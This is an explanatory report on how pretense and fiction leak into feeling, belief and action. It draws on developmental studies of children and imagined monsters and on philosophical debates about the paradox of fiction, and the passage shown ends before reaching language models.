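# How pretense and fiction leak into human feeling and action, and what this shows about language models

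## What quarantine and leakage mean in pretense

Pretense is acting or thinking as if something were so while knowing that it is not. Children begin to pretend in their second year, and adults continue to do it on stage, in role-playing games and, more loosely, when they follow a novel or film. A person can spend an afternoon imagining things she knows to be false without changing her beliefs about the world. Philosophers and psychologists have long tried to explain how people keep what they imagine separate from what they believe. They have also studied cases where the two are not fully separate, and something a person only imagined goes on to affect what she feels, does or thinks.

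The usual example is a toddler's tea party, in which a two-year-old upends an empty teapot over a table. She expects the table to be wet in the game but not in fact. The philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler (2003), in *On the relation between pretense and belief*, used the case to define two features of pretense. Quarantining, or quarantine, means that the child treats events in the game as having effects only in the game and, more generally, does not let what she pretends guide her action in the actual world. Mirroring means that she works out what happens in the game from what happens in reality. Nobody stipulated that the table got wet, but she infers it because real tea poured from a real pot would wet the table. Gendler defines both features as matters of degree, so one episode of pretense may have tighter quarantine than another. Leakage is any effect of pretended or imagined content that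 one would expect quarantine to block.

Adults also quarantine what they imagine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011, revised January 2026) gives the example of someone who imagines winning the lottery but does not expect to find a million dollars in her bank account. The entry also describes an experiment that shows mirroring, in which the psychologist Alan Leslie invited children to an imaginary tea party. When one cup tipped over, the children treated it as empty and the others as full, although all the cups were empty.

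Mirroring makes quarantine harder to explain. To work out that pretend tea wets a pretend table, the child has to use what she knows about real tea. Some philosophers go further and argue that beliefs and imaginings share the same format, so the same kinds of inference run on both. If that is right, it isn't obvious why the child doesn't end up believing what she concludes in the game, or why whatever produces fear and disgust should respond differently to beliefs and imaginings.

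### Leslie's decoupling

Leslie (1987), in *Pretense and Representation*, had already described the problem for belief. Suppose a child who has a mental symbol for cups pretends that a shell is a cup. If pretending simply linked the symbol to shells, the symbol would come to cover both cups and shells. The more she pretended, the less useful the symbol would be, and soon she could not even pretend that a shell was a cup, because for her it would be one. Leslie called this representational abuse. Other people's pretending poses a similar danger. If an infant sees her mother talk into a banana and stores the event with everything else she is learning about the world, she will form false beliefs about bananas or about her mother. So the mind has to mark pretend representations off from the rest, and Leslie was already using the word "quarantined" for this.

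Leslie proposed that the mind decouples pretend representations from ordinary ones. A child looking at a banana has a primary representation, "this is a banana", which simply describes the world. To pretend, she copies it into something like quotation marks. The copy loses its usual ties to the world, much as a person who reports someone else's words does not vouch for them. She can then change the copy to "this banana is a telephone", while the original stays the same and continues to guide what she does with bananas. Leslie added the rule that any conclusion drawn from a quoted premise is also quoted. At a pretend tea party, the child can use her ordinary knowledge of liquids to infer that spilled pretend tea has made the table wet, but this conclusion stays in quotation marks, so she does not come to believe that the table is wet.

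Leslie took the quoted copy to be a representation of a representation, which would make pretending an early form of understanding minds. Nichols and Stich object in *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense* that children pretend a full two years before they pass the standard tests of whether they understand that another person can believe something false. Liao and Gendler (2011), in *Pretense and imagination*, describe rival theories on which a child needs much less, perhaps only the ability to behave in a way that would suit the imagined situation. They also report newer studies, based on where infants look, that seem to find some grasp of false belief at 15 months. This would remove much of the difficulty for Leslie, but they judge the evidence mixed. The more important limit here is that Leslie's rule is only about inference. It explains why the child does not conclude that the table is wet, but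 leaves open whether a pretend monster can frighten her.

### When children pretend, and when they can say so

Liao and Gendler put the first signs of make-believe at about 15 months, when a child may giggle as she treats a piece of cloth as her special bedtime pillow. Such play is widespread by 22 months. Between 24 and 28 months, most children can join fully in an explicit game of pretend, such as pouring "tea" from an empty pot or feeding "cereal" to a toy pig.

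Recognizing pretense in others comes at nearly the same time. At 15 months, children already show few signs of believing that a prop really has its pretend features. At 18 months, they can tell from an adult's behavior alone whether she is pretending, and after an adult has "washed" two dolls, they can pick out the one that is "still wet". Friedman and Leslie (2007), in *The conceptual underpinnings of pretense*, date the start of both abilities to around 18 months. Children take longer to put the difference into words, but by age three they can explain that a child can see and pet a real dog but not a pretend one.

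Parents report that children start pretending earlier than the 18 to 24 months Leslie proposed. Elena Hoicka and a colleague surveyed 900 parents in the UK, the US, Australia and Canada. According to the University of Bristol's *Pioneering research sheds light on how babies and young children understand the art of pretence*, parents described about half of 12-month-olds as pretending regularly and about half of 13-month-olds as recognizing pretense. Hoicka allows that some parents of the youngest children, at four months, may be over-reporting. Part of the gap probably comes from different definitions. The survey counts drinking from an empty cup as an early type of pretending. Leslie's stricter test would require some sign that the child imagines a drink in the cup and isn't just showing that she knows what cups are for.

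Whichever of these dates is right, children act on the difference between a pretend game and reality well before they can explain it. These are separate abilities, so a test of one is a poor test of the other.

### Contagion and export

Three years after defining quarantine, Gendler described its failures in *Imaginative contagion* (2006). She used the title phrase for cases where merely imagining or pretending something has effects that one would expect only from perceiving or believing it. Her examples fall into four kinds: visual imagery, motor imagery (imagining a movement), emotions about fiction, and social priming, in which thinking about a type of person changes one's own conduct. She suggested that contagion is more common than philosophers had recognized, and later proposed a distinct mental state, alief, for automatic reactions that can conflict with belief.

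Martijn Blaauw (2006), in *Belief and pretense*, replied that such cases bear on what imagination is and on what mechanisms of belief formation there are. If imagining something can have some of the effects of believing it, then one cannot define imagination as the state that lacks those effects. And philosophers usually trace beliefs to sources such as perception, memory, testimony and reasoning. Contagion may be another such source, though presumably not a reliable one. How far the argument applies depends on the case, because Blaauw describes the results of contagion as beliefs or something like beliefs, and a racing pulse at the cinema is not obviously either.

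People also carry attitudes out of a fiction on purpose. The philosopher Alex Fisher calls this export in *Self-Involving Imagination*. A person exports an attitude when she keeps it after taking it on in imagination because she judges that it fits the real world. For example, someone playing a patient diplomat in a role-playing game might find that patience gets her further than shouting and resolve to try it at work. In what Fisher calls contagion, she would acquire the attitude without judging that it fits. His example, borrowed from the philosopher David Velleman, is a smoker who keeps pretending to dislike cigarettes and have no craving for them until both become true.

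The smoker's case is contagion rather than export, even though he is glad of the result. Before he began pretending, he already thought it would be good not to want cigarettes, but it was the sustained pretending that rid him of the craving, not that thought. Contagion can therefore be welcome. It differs from export because the person's judgment does not cause the change.

Only contagion is leakage in the strict sense. Someone who exports an attitude has examined it and let it through, so if the attitude is bad, the fault lies in her judgment, not her quarantine. An observer who sees only the changed behavior may be unable to tell export from contagion.

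### How much occurs, and how much a person can bear

The question of how much leakage there is in human pretense can mean either how much occurs or how much can occur before a person is no longer pretending.

The literature looks divided on how much leakage occurs. Fisher holds that imagined attitudes rarely, if ever, leak. Andrea Rivadulla-Duró (2025), in *The Prima Facie View of Perceptual Imagination*, argues that effects of imagining on attitudes and behavior are part of the mind's normal functioning. She reviews clinical and experimental work in which people picture something, know throughout that they are only picturing it, and come away with somewhat altered fears, expectations or motivation. She explains these changes by proposing that associative memory handles a mental image much as it handles something seen, even when the person knows she is imagining it.

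Fisher and Rivadulla-Duró disagree less than they seem to. Fisher mostly means whole attitudes, especially vile ones. For example, players who imagine wanting to murder someone do not then want to. Rivadulla-Duró also counts partial shifts that the person may never notice, and how much leakage one finds depends heavily on what one counts. Her review sets aside fiction and active pretense, so her conclusion applies to the tea party only if pretending draws on the same imagery.

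Neither position settles how much leakage a person can bear, but the definition of pretense gives part of the answer. Leslie insisted that a pretender must perceive the actual situation correctly at the time of pretending. Someone who jumps up because she wrongly thinks there is a spider on the table is acting as if there were a spider, but she isn't pretending. If leakage makes a person lose the knowledge that the game is a game, she is no longer pretending but mistaken. She can feel quite strong fear without losing that knowledge, so a modest effect on belief could end pretense that a large effect on feeling may leave intact.

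The boundary between imagination and belief may be blurred in places. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Susanna Schellenberg has argued that an actor deep in a role partly loses sight of the fact that she is imagining, and so enters a state between imagination and belief. Shen-yi Liao and Tyler Doggett replied that a theory which merges the two attitudes because of borderline cases is unlikely to explain much. On either view, most pretending doesn't go nearly that far. In this report, "tolerated leakage" is a working term for leakage that leaves a person able to say what is real, to stop, and to avoid acting on the pretense where it does not apply.

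Deciding whether a case qualifies requires recording what the leakage affects, how large the effect is, how long it lasts, and whether the person can stop it.

Suppose the child at the tea party announces that the tea is scalding. The pretense may leak into feeling, making her uneasy about the cup, or into readiness to act, making her hand tense as it comes near. It may leak into action if she refuses to touch the cup when her father clears the table, or into belief if she seriously warns him that it will burn him. These effects need not come in order, since a person can pick up a belief from a story without feeling much.

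The size of an effect means little without a comparison. It helps to compare the child's behavior with how she treats a cup that really is hot, and with how she treats a cup that nobody has pretended anything about. She may be strikingly more reluctant than she is with the plain cup and still show only a slight reluctance compared with how she treats the hot one.

Fisher's *Infectious Imagination* distinguishes immediate from delayed contagion. In immediate contagion, a state persists after the imagining stops, as when a filmgoer stays jumpy after leaving a horror film. In delayed contagion, the state goes away and comes back, sometimes days later. Fisher attributes delayed contagion to habit, and so expects it mainly in people who repeatedly take on the same role. A researcher who tests people only once, right after they stop pretending, would miss it.

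Stopping includes ending both the pretense and its effect. The child may well end the pretense without ending its effect, since she can declare the party over and still dislike the cup. Quarantine usually happens automatically, but Fisher points out that people can also work at it. An actor can hold back from losing herself in a part, though this may weaken her performance. Drama therapists have patients put on a mask or costume for a role and explicitly give the role up afterwards, noting how they differ from the person they played. Fisher gives no figures on how well such practices work.

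## The child and the imagined monster in the box

Leslie's rule about inference left open whether a monster can frighten the child who made it up. Paul Harris and four colleagues tested this in *Monsters, Ghosts and Witches* (1991). They had four- and six-year-olds imagine creatures inside empty boxes and then watched what the children did with the boxes.

They first checked that the children could tell real things from imagined ones. They asked about ordinary objects such as a cup, imagined ordinary objects, and imagined supernatural beings such as a flying witch. The children said whether each was real and whether other people could see it. Between 86 and 90 percent of the answers were correct.

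Each child then imagined a puppy in one box and a monster in another. *A Developmental Investigation of Children's Imaginary Companions* (Taylor, Cartwright and Carlson, 1993) describes the monster as one that likes to bite children's fingers. The child had to choose which box to put her finger into, and whether she would rather use a stick. She then said whether the creatures were real and had to explore the box she had chosen. Most of the children insisted that the monster was only pretend, but they still tended to avoid its box, and those who did approach it preferred the stick.

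A child who has just played a game with an adult may only be playing along. In a later experiment, the experimenter therefore left the room while a camera recorded what the child did alone. When the experimenter came back and asked about the creature, children who had called it pretend seemed less certain, and some said they had wondered whether it might be in the box after all. Harris and his colleagues concluded that children can tell the imaginary from the real but are still somewhat tempted to believe that something they made up is there.

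Johnson and Harris (1994) ran a version without a monster. Children aged four and six checked that two boxes were empty, then imagined a fairy or an ice-cream cone in one of them. When asked whether it was really there, 84 percent said they were just pretending. Some of the children still looked inside when left alone for two minutes. Johnson and Harris sorted the children into credulous and skeptical groups. The credulous children were more likely to open the box with the imagined contents, admitted wondering whether the thing was inside, and appealed to magic to explain how it could be there. The skeptical children mostly left the boxes alone and insisted they were empty.

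The same child answered correctly and then, minutes later, acted warily or hopefully. A researcher who had asked only the opening questions would have found very little leakage. But the boxes are a poor measure of how strong the leakage is. A child loses nothing by choosing the puppy, so even faint unease about the monster could determine the choice.

### How firmly children know what is real

Perhaps the children were never sure the monster was pretend, so their behavior didn't contradict anything they firmly knew. In a 2002 review, the psychologists Alison Bourchier and Alyson Davis pointed out that what the children in the 1991 study said was inconsistent in itself, as well as with what they did. The children called the monster pretend at the start but admitted doubts at the end. Harris and his colleagues had also warned against reading the result as a conflict between words and deeds.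 Jacqueline Woolley (1997) was more skeptical of the later answers. A child who has just done something odd and has to explain it to an adult may use the game as an excuse, without ever having believed in the monster.

From an early age, children can answer simple questions about what is real and what is imagined. Wellman and Estes (1986) told three- to five-year-olds about pairs such as a boy who has a cookie and a boy who is thinking about one, and asked which cookie could be seen or eaten the next day. Most answered correctly, and when the children sorted such things into real and not real, they were right 88 percent of the time. Harris and his colleagues suspected that children might do this well only with unexciting things like cookies.

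Children find pictures of stranger things harder to judge. In *Is it real or is it fiction?*, Martarelli and Mast (2013) showed 40 real and 40 fantastical images to children aged three to eight and a few adults, who had to decide as fast as they could whether each thing existed on earth. They scored how well people told the two kinds apart, from 0 for guessing to 4.5 for perfect. Three- and four-year-olds averaged 1.4, five- and six-year-olds 2.8, seven- and eight-year-olds 3.1 and adults 4.0. Children of all ages tended to err by calling fantastical things real, but adults did not. The children also took longer to classify fantastical things correctly than real ones. Martarelli and Mast connect this with the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's theory that people first accept whatever they see or hear as true and reject it only in a second step. If he is right, a child needs some effort to judge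 that something isn't real, and she may not always make that effort.

In *Revisiting the Fantasy–Reality Distinction*, Woolley and Ghossainy (2013) review the literature and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that children are as likely to doubt as to believe, and often refuse to believe in new things that are real. They attribute this to children's limited ability to judge how much they know. The disagreement may come partly from the materials used, since a convincing color photograph is stronger evidence that a thing exists than a stranger's description.

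Some of the apparent confusion comes from forcing a child to choose between "real" and "pretend". Sharon and Woolley (2004), in *Do monsters dream?*, let three- to five-year-olds sort pictures of people and fantastical beings into trays for "real", "pretend" and "not sure". Only about a third of the placements were correct, but 21 percent went in the "not sure" tray. In a separate task, the children said whether each being slept, had parents or could travel the whole world in one night. In this task the four- and five-year-olds distinguished people from fantastical beings more clearly, and they gave more human properties to the beings they had sorted as real. A child who is unsure whether monsters exist may still know that a monster would not be much like a person.

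The word "real" can mean that something exists, or that it is genuine rather than an imitation. Bunce and Harris (2014), in *Is it real?*, showed children and adults pictures of television characters such as Bob the Builder, and photographs of people dressed up as them. They asked whether each figure was "the real" Bob and, separately, whether he lived in the real world. Among children with an average age of just over four, 67 percent reliably answered the first question correctly, but only 15 percent did so for the second. The share who reliably answered the second question correctly rose to 45 percent at five and 95 percent in adults. The younger children's most common mistake was to answer both questions as if they were about genuineness.

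A four-year-old who says "it's only a pretend monster" may mean that the thing in the box is not a proper monster, so her statement is weaker evidence than it seems. This is less of a problem for the opening questions in the 1991 study, because Harris and his colleagues also asked whether other people could see the thing.

Children's knowledge about monsters in particular improves quickly. Bunce and Harris cite a 2008 study in which Liat Sayfan and Kristin Lagattuta found that nearly two thirds of three-year-olds said creatures such as monsters and witches exist, compared with only 6 percent of five-year-olds. Shaky knowledge is therefore a plausible explanation for how the youngest children in these experiments behaved, but a much weaker one for the six-year-olds.

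### Likelihood, curiosity and fear

Harris's preferred explanation was that imagining the creature makes it seem more likely. This explanation relies on the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge an event more probable when an example comes easily to mind. Someone who can readily recall a plane crash, for instance, will tend to overrate the chance of another. Similarly, a child who has just pictured a monster in the box can easily bring that possibility to mind, so she may give it too much weight even though she knows where the idea came from. Harris and his colleagues also considered whether children are unsure if imagined things can become real. Johnson and Harris later rejected this explanation because few children suggested that their imagining had put anything in the box.

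Availability should work for ordinary objects too, and it seems to. Woolley and Wellman (1993) asked three-year-olds to imagine something like a pencil inside an empty box, and about half then said they would find one there. Pencils aren't frightening, so fear cannot account for the answers. Woolley and Wellman acknowledged that children this young might have misunderstood the words.

*Individual and developmental differences in children's understanding of the fantasy‐reality distinction* (Bourchier and Davis, 2000) reports a more direct test with children aged four to seven. It used three kinds of animal: one the child would love to hold, one she would hate to hold and one she wouldn't mind holding. The children imagined the animals in boxes in one task and put pictures of them in the boxes in the other. They then chose which boxes to open and which to throw away. Afterward, the experimenter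 said the pretending was over and left the room.

The children behaved the same way after placing pictures as after pretending. Bourchier and Davis took this to support availability, since a picture brings an animal to mind just as imagining it does. The result also counts against the idea that children open the boxes only to carry on the game. But it is a less interesting case of leakage, because if a picture of a disliked animal is enough to put a child off a box, her reluctance may have little to do with pretense. We wouldn't describe her reaction to the picture as a failure of quarantine.

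In their second experiment, Bourchier and Davis also watched the children alone before anyone had mentioned what might be in the boxes. Most of the children opened them, so opening a box is weak evidence that a child expects to find something she has imagined. In the first experiment, the six- and seven-year-olds had opened the boxes more often than the younger children, and the researchers suggested that they may have suspected a trick. In the second, the age differences disappeared, and so did the link between what children did when asked and what they did alone.

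Curiosity may also explain much of a result by Eugene Subbotsky (1994). He told four- to six-year-olds a story about a box that turned pictures into objects when someone said magic words. Most denied that this could really happen. Left alone with a similar box, 90 percent tried the words. Subbotsky concluded that children hold two inconsistent sets of beliefs, one for talking and one for acting. But saying the words takes almost no effort, so even a child who thinks they almost certainly won't work has a reason to try them.

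Curiosity cannot easily explain why a child would prefer the puppy's box to the monster's, or a stick to a finger. A child who only wants to know what is in the boxes has no reason to treat them differently.

Golomb and Galasso (1995) suggested that the children were still playing. In their version, the experimenter clearly ended the pretense and offered the child toys. Most children had again called the monster pretend, and what they said and did at the boxes seemed to continue the game. But the toys and the announcement came together, so either could have produced the result. The experimenter also stayed in the room, and children are less inclined to try anything magical, and may worry about seeming naughty, when an experimenter is present. Golomb and Galasso noted that some children seemed really frightened of the monster while stating clearly that monsters were pretend. So even if the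 children were continuing the game, it was affecting how some of them felt.

That fits a Japanese study with the same boxes. Tomita, Kosaka and colleagues (2003), in *The Influences of the Situational Actuality, Recognition of Real Existence*, asked children to imagine a monster in one of two boxes. Some children first heard a monster story, and for others the experimenter put on a witch costume. What children said about the boxes was related to whether they thought such creatures existed, but what they did when left alone was related instead to the feelings that the imagining had stirred up. These are correlations, so they cannot show that feeling drove the behavior, but they would make sense if children answered mainly from what they believed and acted mainly on how they felt.

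No single explanation covers all of the children's responses. Curiosity explains much of why they open the box. Availability, the tendency to judge something more likely when it comes to mind easily, explains the passing thought that a monster might be inside. Explaining the avoidance also requires feeling, because a child who thinks a monster is slightly more likely has no reason to pick up a stick unless the thought is unpleasant. For most children, then, imagining the monster mainly affects their feelings and readiness to act. A credulous minority may also briefly entertain the belief that it is there.

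The evidence is mixed on whether these credulous children are the ones who spend the most time in fantasy. Taylor and colleagues studied four-year-olds with and without imaginary companions, the invisible friends that many preschoolers keep up for months, and found no difference in how well they told fantasy from reality. The companions in that study were well established and mostly pleasant, unlike a finger-biting monster that an adult has just suggested. Sharon and Woolley found that children who spent more time in fantasy were better than their peers at telling fantasy from reality, perhaps because they learn through practice what imagining can and cannot do.

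Results were different when something frightening appeared. In *The ability of children with imaginary companions*, Bouldin and Pratt (2001) had 80 children aged four to eight describe a monster, then without warning projected a monster-shaped silhouette in the room. Children with imaginary companions were more likely to consider that it might be a monster. But many of the others considered it too, and Bouldin and Pratt suspected that children's credulity mattered rather than how much they pretended. The children could also see the silhouette, and it is more reasonable to wonder about an unexplained shape on the wall than about a box they had just found empty.

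### When someone needs the real thing

In all these experiments, the children had nothing to lose by acting as if the imagined creature might be there. Woolley and Phelps (1994) tested what happens when a mistake would matter to someone. One of their four boxes held a real object, such as a sock. The child imagined the same object in the second box, the third was empty, and the fourth stayed closed. Another adult then came in and asked for a sock because she needed one. If the child offered a box, the adult asked whether the child was sure there was a sock inside and whether it was real or pretend.

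Almost all the children handed over the box with the real sock, and most described its contents correctly. They may have been somewhat unsure about the imagined sock, but they did not act on it when doing so would have let someone down. The three-year-olds were more likely than the older children to say the imagined sock was really in the box, but even at that age, imagining it mostly affected what children said rather than which box they handed over.

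For most of the children, then, any leakage was of the tolerated kind. But the comparison with the monster is imperfect, because the children had seen the real sock go into its box, which made the right choice easy, and a sock isn't frightening. A closer test would give a child a practical reason to reach into the monster's box, such as fetching a toy that someone needed. Leakage would be slight if she hesitated briefly before reaching in, but if she refused, it would be affecting her actions outside the game.

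### Creatures that adults vouch for

Children also believe in many beings because adults tell them to. Woolley, Boerger and Markman (2004) invented one, the Candy Witch, a friendly witch who comes on Halloween and swaps a child's candy for a toy. About a week before Halloween, they visited preschool classes, told a story about her and made puppets of her with the children. Some parents agreed to stage a visit at home. Afterwards, 66 percent of the children said she was real, 25 percent said she was pretend, and 9 percent were unsure. They believed in her about as much as in Santa Claus or the Easter Bunny, and many said they were certain.

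The children's belief in the Candy Witch isn't leakage, though it looks like a far more serious confusion than the one with the boxes. Leakage starts from something a child knows she is imagining, and here only the adults were pretending. A child who accepted the Candy Witch acquired a false belief in the usual way, from people she had reason to trust, and in some homes she had a new toy as proof.

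The same applies to a study by Lee and colleagues (2002). They presented three- to six-year-olds with a story or a staged event in which a person said a ghost had jumped out of a book and broken a glass. All the three-year-olds and 55 percent of the four-year-olds accepted the claim. The children may have been unsure whether ghosts can leave books, but someone had also told them that one did.

Beliefs of this kind respond to evidence. *Weighing the evidence*, a thesis on children aged four to seven, introduced beings that were supposed to grant wishes and varied how many of three wishes came true. Children were more inclined to believe when more wishes came true, and older children tracked the results better. Similarly, in the Candy Witch study, the older children among those she had "visited" believed in her more strongly. Adults had faked the evidence of her visits, so the older children's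 better grasp of evidence made them easier to fool.

Children also notice how adults talk. In Harris and colleagues (2006), six-year-olds were confident that ghosts and mermaids do not exist. They were more willing to believe in beings such as God, whom the adults around them treat as real, though they were less sure of these beings than of germs. Harris suggests that children pick up on the difference between an adult saying "I believe in God" and an adult taking germs for granted when telling them not to touch something.

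The 66 percent figure calls for some caution. The children also called their teacher real, and Woolley and her colleagues doubted that the children meant the same thing by "real" in both cases. Bunce and Harris add that some may have thought they were being asked whether this was a genuine witch or a person in a costume.

The difference between acquired belief and leakage matters when a parent tries to reassure a child. If the child believes in the Candy Witch, hearing that there is no such witch is new information and may well change her mind. But a child who is afraid of the monster she imagined in the box learns nothing new from hearing that it isn't there, because she has just said so herself.

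### Monsters at bedtime

Children also imagine monsters at home, in the dark, with no experimenter to end the game. In *Interview with Alison Bourchier* (Smyth, 2001), Bourchier herself remembered being completely terrified as a child of the monsters she imagined under her bed. Shiels, Uhlmann and colleagues (2024) report in *Fears and Worries at Nighttime in Young Children* that almost 60 percent of four- to six-year-olds have some difficulty with fear at night, and that roughly 10 to 30 percent of children have severe and persistent fears that disturb their sleep.

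These figures cover fear of the dark, burglars and separation from parents as well as fear of monsters. *Nighttime fears in children* found that, in a recent sample of 34 children with such fears, 17 worried about monsters, ghosts or other imaginary creatures and 16 about real dangers such as robbers and kidnappers. Some of what children fear at night therefore exists, even if it isn't present.

Children with severe fears seem to be worse at telling fantasy from reality. Live Science's *Fearful Kids Can't Separate Fantasy from Reality* reports this finding from Zisenwine and colleagues (2013), who compared 80 children aged four to six who had severe nighttime fears with 32 who did not. The fearful children might be afraid because they don't know that monsters are unreal, but fear might also worsen their answers even if they began with as good a grasp of the distinction as the others. Samuels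 and Taylor (1994) found that children made more mistakes about whether an event could really happen when the event was frightening, and were more likely to call a real event fantasy when it was upsetting.

Ignorance also seems a poor explanation for children's ordinary fears. Only 6 percent of the five-year-olds in Sayfan and Lagattuta's 2008 study thought that monsters and similar creatures exist. Yet *Research on Alleviating Children's Nighttime Fear Using a Digital Game*, which reviews earlier surveys, reports that children aged four to six mainly fear ghosts, monsters and nightmares at night. The two findings come from different samples, and a child may doubt at bedtime what she told a researcher that morning. But so few of the five-year-olds believed in monsters that the findings still suggest many children are afraid of monsters they would say don't exist.

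According to the same review, the fear of imaginary creatures clearly declines only at ages 10 to 12, when fears of injury and intruders have grown. Nighttime fear as a whole does not become rarer over these years. *Sleep‐related disorders in children* gives rates of 59 percent at ages 4 to 6, 85 percent at 7 to 9 and 80 percent at 10 to 12. Older children seem to fear burglars instead of monsters, and because burglars exist, children cannot dismiss this fear by reminding themselves that its object is imaginary.

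Whether knowing that a monster is unreal comforts a child depends partly on whether she thinks to use that knowledge. Sayfan and Lagattuta (2009) told young children and adults stories about a child who meets something that looks like a real or an imaginary frightening creature, and asked what would help her feel less afraid. With age, participants more often suggested that she remind herself what is real and what is not. Younger children more often suggested changing the pretense, for instance by imagining that the dragon is nice. The study did not test whether these strategies reduce fear, but the answers suggest that a preschooler who knows the monster is unreal does not readily use that knowledge to calm herself. She becomes more likely to do so in the early school years, a few years after she can correctly say that the monster is not real.

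A younger child's suggestion is reasonable. If the problem is how the monster makes her feel, a friendlier monster may help more than a correct statement about monsters. *(Why) Do You Like Scary Movies?*, a review of research on horror films, offers some indirect support. It describes experiments in which children first watched a tape that gradually introduced them to snakes, or played with a rubber tarantula, and later saw a scary scene with the same kind of animal. They were less afraid than children without that preparation, and it worked for children as young as five. The preparation made the animal more familiar without teaching them anything about whether the film was real. A parent who draws the monster under the bed with her child, and gives it a silly hat, may be doing much the same.

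## The viewer who fears the green slime and the paradox of fiction

Adults know much better than preschoolers which creatures exist, but invented ones still frighten them. Philosophers usually discuss this using an example Kendall Walton published in 1978. Charles is watching a horror film about a green slime that destroys everything in its path. A head rises out of the slime, two eyes settle on the camera, and the slime speeds up toward the audience. Charles shrieks and clutches his chair. His pulse races, his palms sweat, and afterwards he says he was terrified. But he knows throughout that the slime isn't real, and he doesn't think of leaving the cinema or calling the police.

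Charles is a cleaner case than the children with the monster in the box, some of whom admitted wondering whether the monster might be there after all. Walton stipulated that Charles doesn't even half-believe the slime is real or have a gut feeling that it is, so if anything has leaked out of the film, it isn't a belief.

The example illustrates the paradox of fiction, the puzzle of how we can feel for characters and events that we know do not exist. The philosopher Colin Radford raised it in 1975, and later writers usually set it out as three claims:

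1. We feel real emotions about fictional characters and events.
2. We feel real emotions only about things that we believe exist.
3. We do not believe that fictional characters and events exist.

Each claim sounds right, but any two rule out the third. Radford's own paper does not state the paradox in this form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotional Responses to Fiction* notes, and philosophers word the claims slightly differently. They also disagree about what kind of state Charles's fear is and whether quarantine should have blocked it, so their answers to the paradox bear on whether the fear is leakage.

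### Whether the audience believes in the slime

Charles's fear would be unsurprising if he believed in the slime while the film lasted, as Coleridge's phrase about suspending disbelief suggests. But his quarantine would then have failed completely, and by Leslie's test he would be making a mistake, not pretending.

Few philosophers now take this route, mainly because Charles doesn't behave like someone who believes the slime is real. Katherine Thomson-Jones, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that a viewer who really forgot that a zombie army was fictional would be too frightened to appreciate the special effects.

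Jake Quilty-Dunn (2015) defends a more limited version for films. On his account, the visual system treats a face on the screen much like one across the table and forms a belief that someone is there, even though the viewer, on reflection, believes that nobody is. Noël Carroll, a philosopher of film and horror, had already argued that films do not fool the eye in this way, since viewers cannot see around the side of a character by moving their heads. Even if Quilty-Dunn is right about films, his account would not explain why readers pity Anna Karenina, since a novel shows them no faces.

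Dong An makes a newer proposal in a 2026 journal issue on the subject. According to the issue's editors, Sacco, Vidmar Jovanovic and Viola, in *Emotions and Fiction*, An argues that audiences believe in fictional characters for a practical reason, which is that doing so lets them enjoy the work properly. If so, the belief is unusual, because people who hold it still stay in their seats and say that the characters are invented. It seems so close to imagining that calling it belief changes little.

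### Radford and the irrational audience

Radford began with an example from outside fiction. Suppose a man in a bar tells you a story about his sister's suffering, and you are upset for her. He then admits that he invented the story and has no sister. Your distress should go away, and normally does. A reader of *Anna Karenina* knows from the first page that Anna doesn't exist but pities her anyway. Radford could find no difference between pity for real people and pity for fictional characters that would justify the reader's response. He concluded that being moved by fiction, though natural, involves us in "inconsistency and so incoherence".

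Nobody can consistently accept all three claims, so there is some dispute about what Radford meant. On one reading, he thought that audiences both believe and disbelieve in the characters. In *Fiction, Emotion, and Recalcitrance*, another paper in the 2026 issue, Friend and Grzankowski read him more charitably, as making a point about when emotions are appropriate. People can feel pity without believing that anyone is suffering, but their pity is out of place, as is fear of a spider they know is harmless. On this reading, the claim that emotions need belief is a standard that audiences knowingly break.

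The main problem with Radford's view is that audiences feel no pressure to stop having these emotions. A woman who fears a harmless spider, or is still angry with her partner over something he did only in her dream, usually thinks she ought to get over it. Charles, by contrast, bought a ticket hoping the film would frighten him, and could reasonably complain if it didn't.

Radford replied that people put up with plenty of incoherence. They cheer for a team on television, knowing it cannot affect the game, and they fear death even if they think it is no worse than dreamless sleep. These comparisons make it credible that people are often irrational without being troubled by it, but they help him only partly. Someone who thinks hard about the spider will usually concede that her fear is silly, whereas thinking hard about *Anna Karenina* tends to make readers pity Anna more.

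Radford also seems to condemn too much. He described a man who weeps at the thought that his friend Jean, a devoted mother of six, might have been unable to have children. The man's wife calls him silly and maudlin, and most people would agree. But someone who missed a flight that later crashed may well shake when she thinks about where she would have been sitting, and nobody would call her silly. The problem with the weeping man seems to be that he feels so much about such a remote possibility, not that he feels something about an event that never happened.

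If Radford is right, Charles's fear is leakage. It is ordinary fear, which by the ordinary standard is appropriate only when there is some danger, but the film has produced it with only imagined danger. This leak into feeling is of the tolerated kind, because Charles can still say that there is no slime, can walk out if he likes, and does nothing that would make sense only if the slime were real.

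### Walton's quasi-fear

Walton denied that Charles is afraid of the slime. He thought that watching a film or reading a novel is a game of make-believe, like when children pretend a couch is a house. The couch is a prop, meaning that facts about it determine what is true in the game. If a child sits on the couch, then in the game she is in the house.

The images on the screen are props in Charles's game, and in a way Charles is a prop too. He knows that in the game a slime is coming for him, and this knowledge makes his heart pound and his muscles tighten. Walton named the resulting state quasi-fear. Charles's quasi-fear makes it true in the game that he is afraid, much as a child who runs across the lawn makes it true in her game that she is fleeing a monster.

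In 1978, Walton declined to call this fear because he relied on the principle that fear involves a belief that one is in danger, which Charles lacks. He later accepted that this principle fails even outside fiction. *How Emotions About Fictional Objects Motivate Behavior* (Scarantino, 2026) goes through the counterexamples. A rabid dog attacked Frances when she was a child, and she is afraid of sweet old Fido even though she lets her own children play with him. Aaron is afraid of flying although he believes it is safe.

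By 1990, Walton had therefore come to base his argument mainly on action. Frances flees when Fido approaches, and Aaron, once on the plane, has to fight the temptation to get off. Walton argued that to fear something, one must be motivated to avoid it. Charles has no inclination to leave, so whatever he feels is not fear of the slime.

In *Quasi-Emotions Revisited*, Van Leeuwen (2024) describes this idea as one of the most enduring sources of resistance to Walton's work. Part of the resistance comes from how fear at the cinema feels. Charles doesn't feel as if he is playing a game, and he can't switch off his fear the way a child can stop acting scared when her father chases her.

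Walton answered that much imagining comes unbidden and leaves a person feeling more like a spectator of what she imagines than its author. He also claimed that quasi-fear is an emotion, though a different one from fear, and he never said that Charles was faking.

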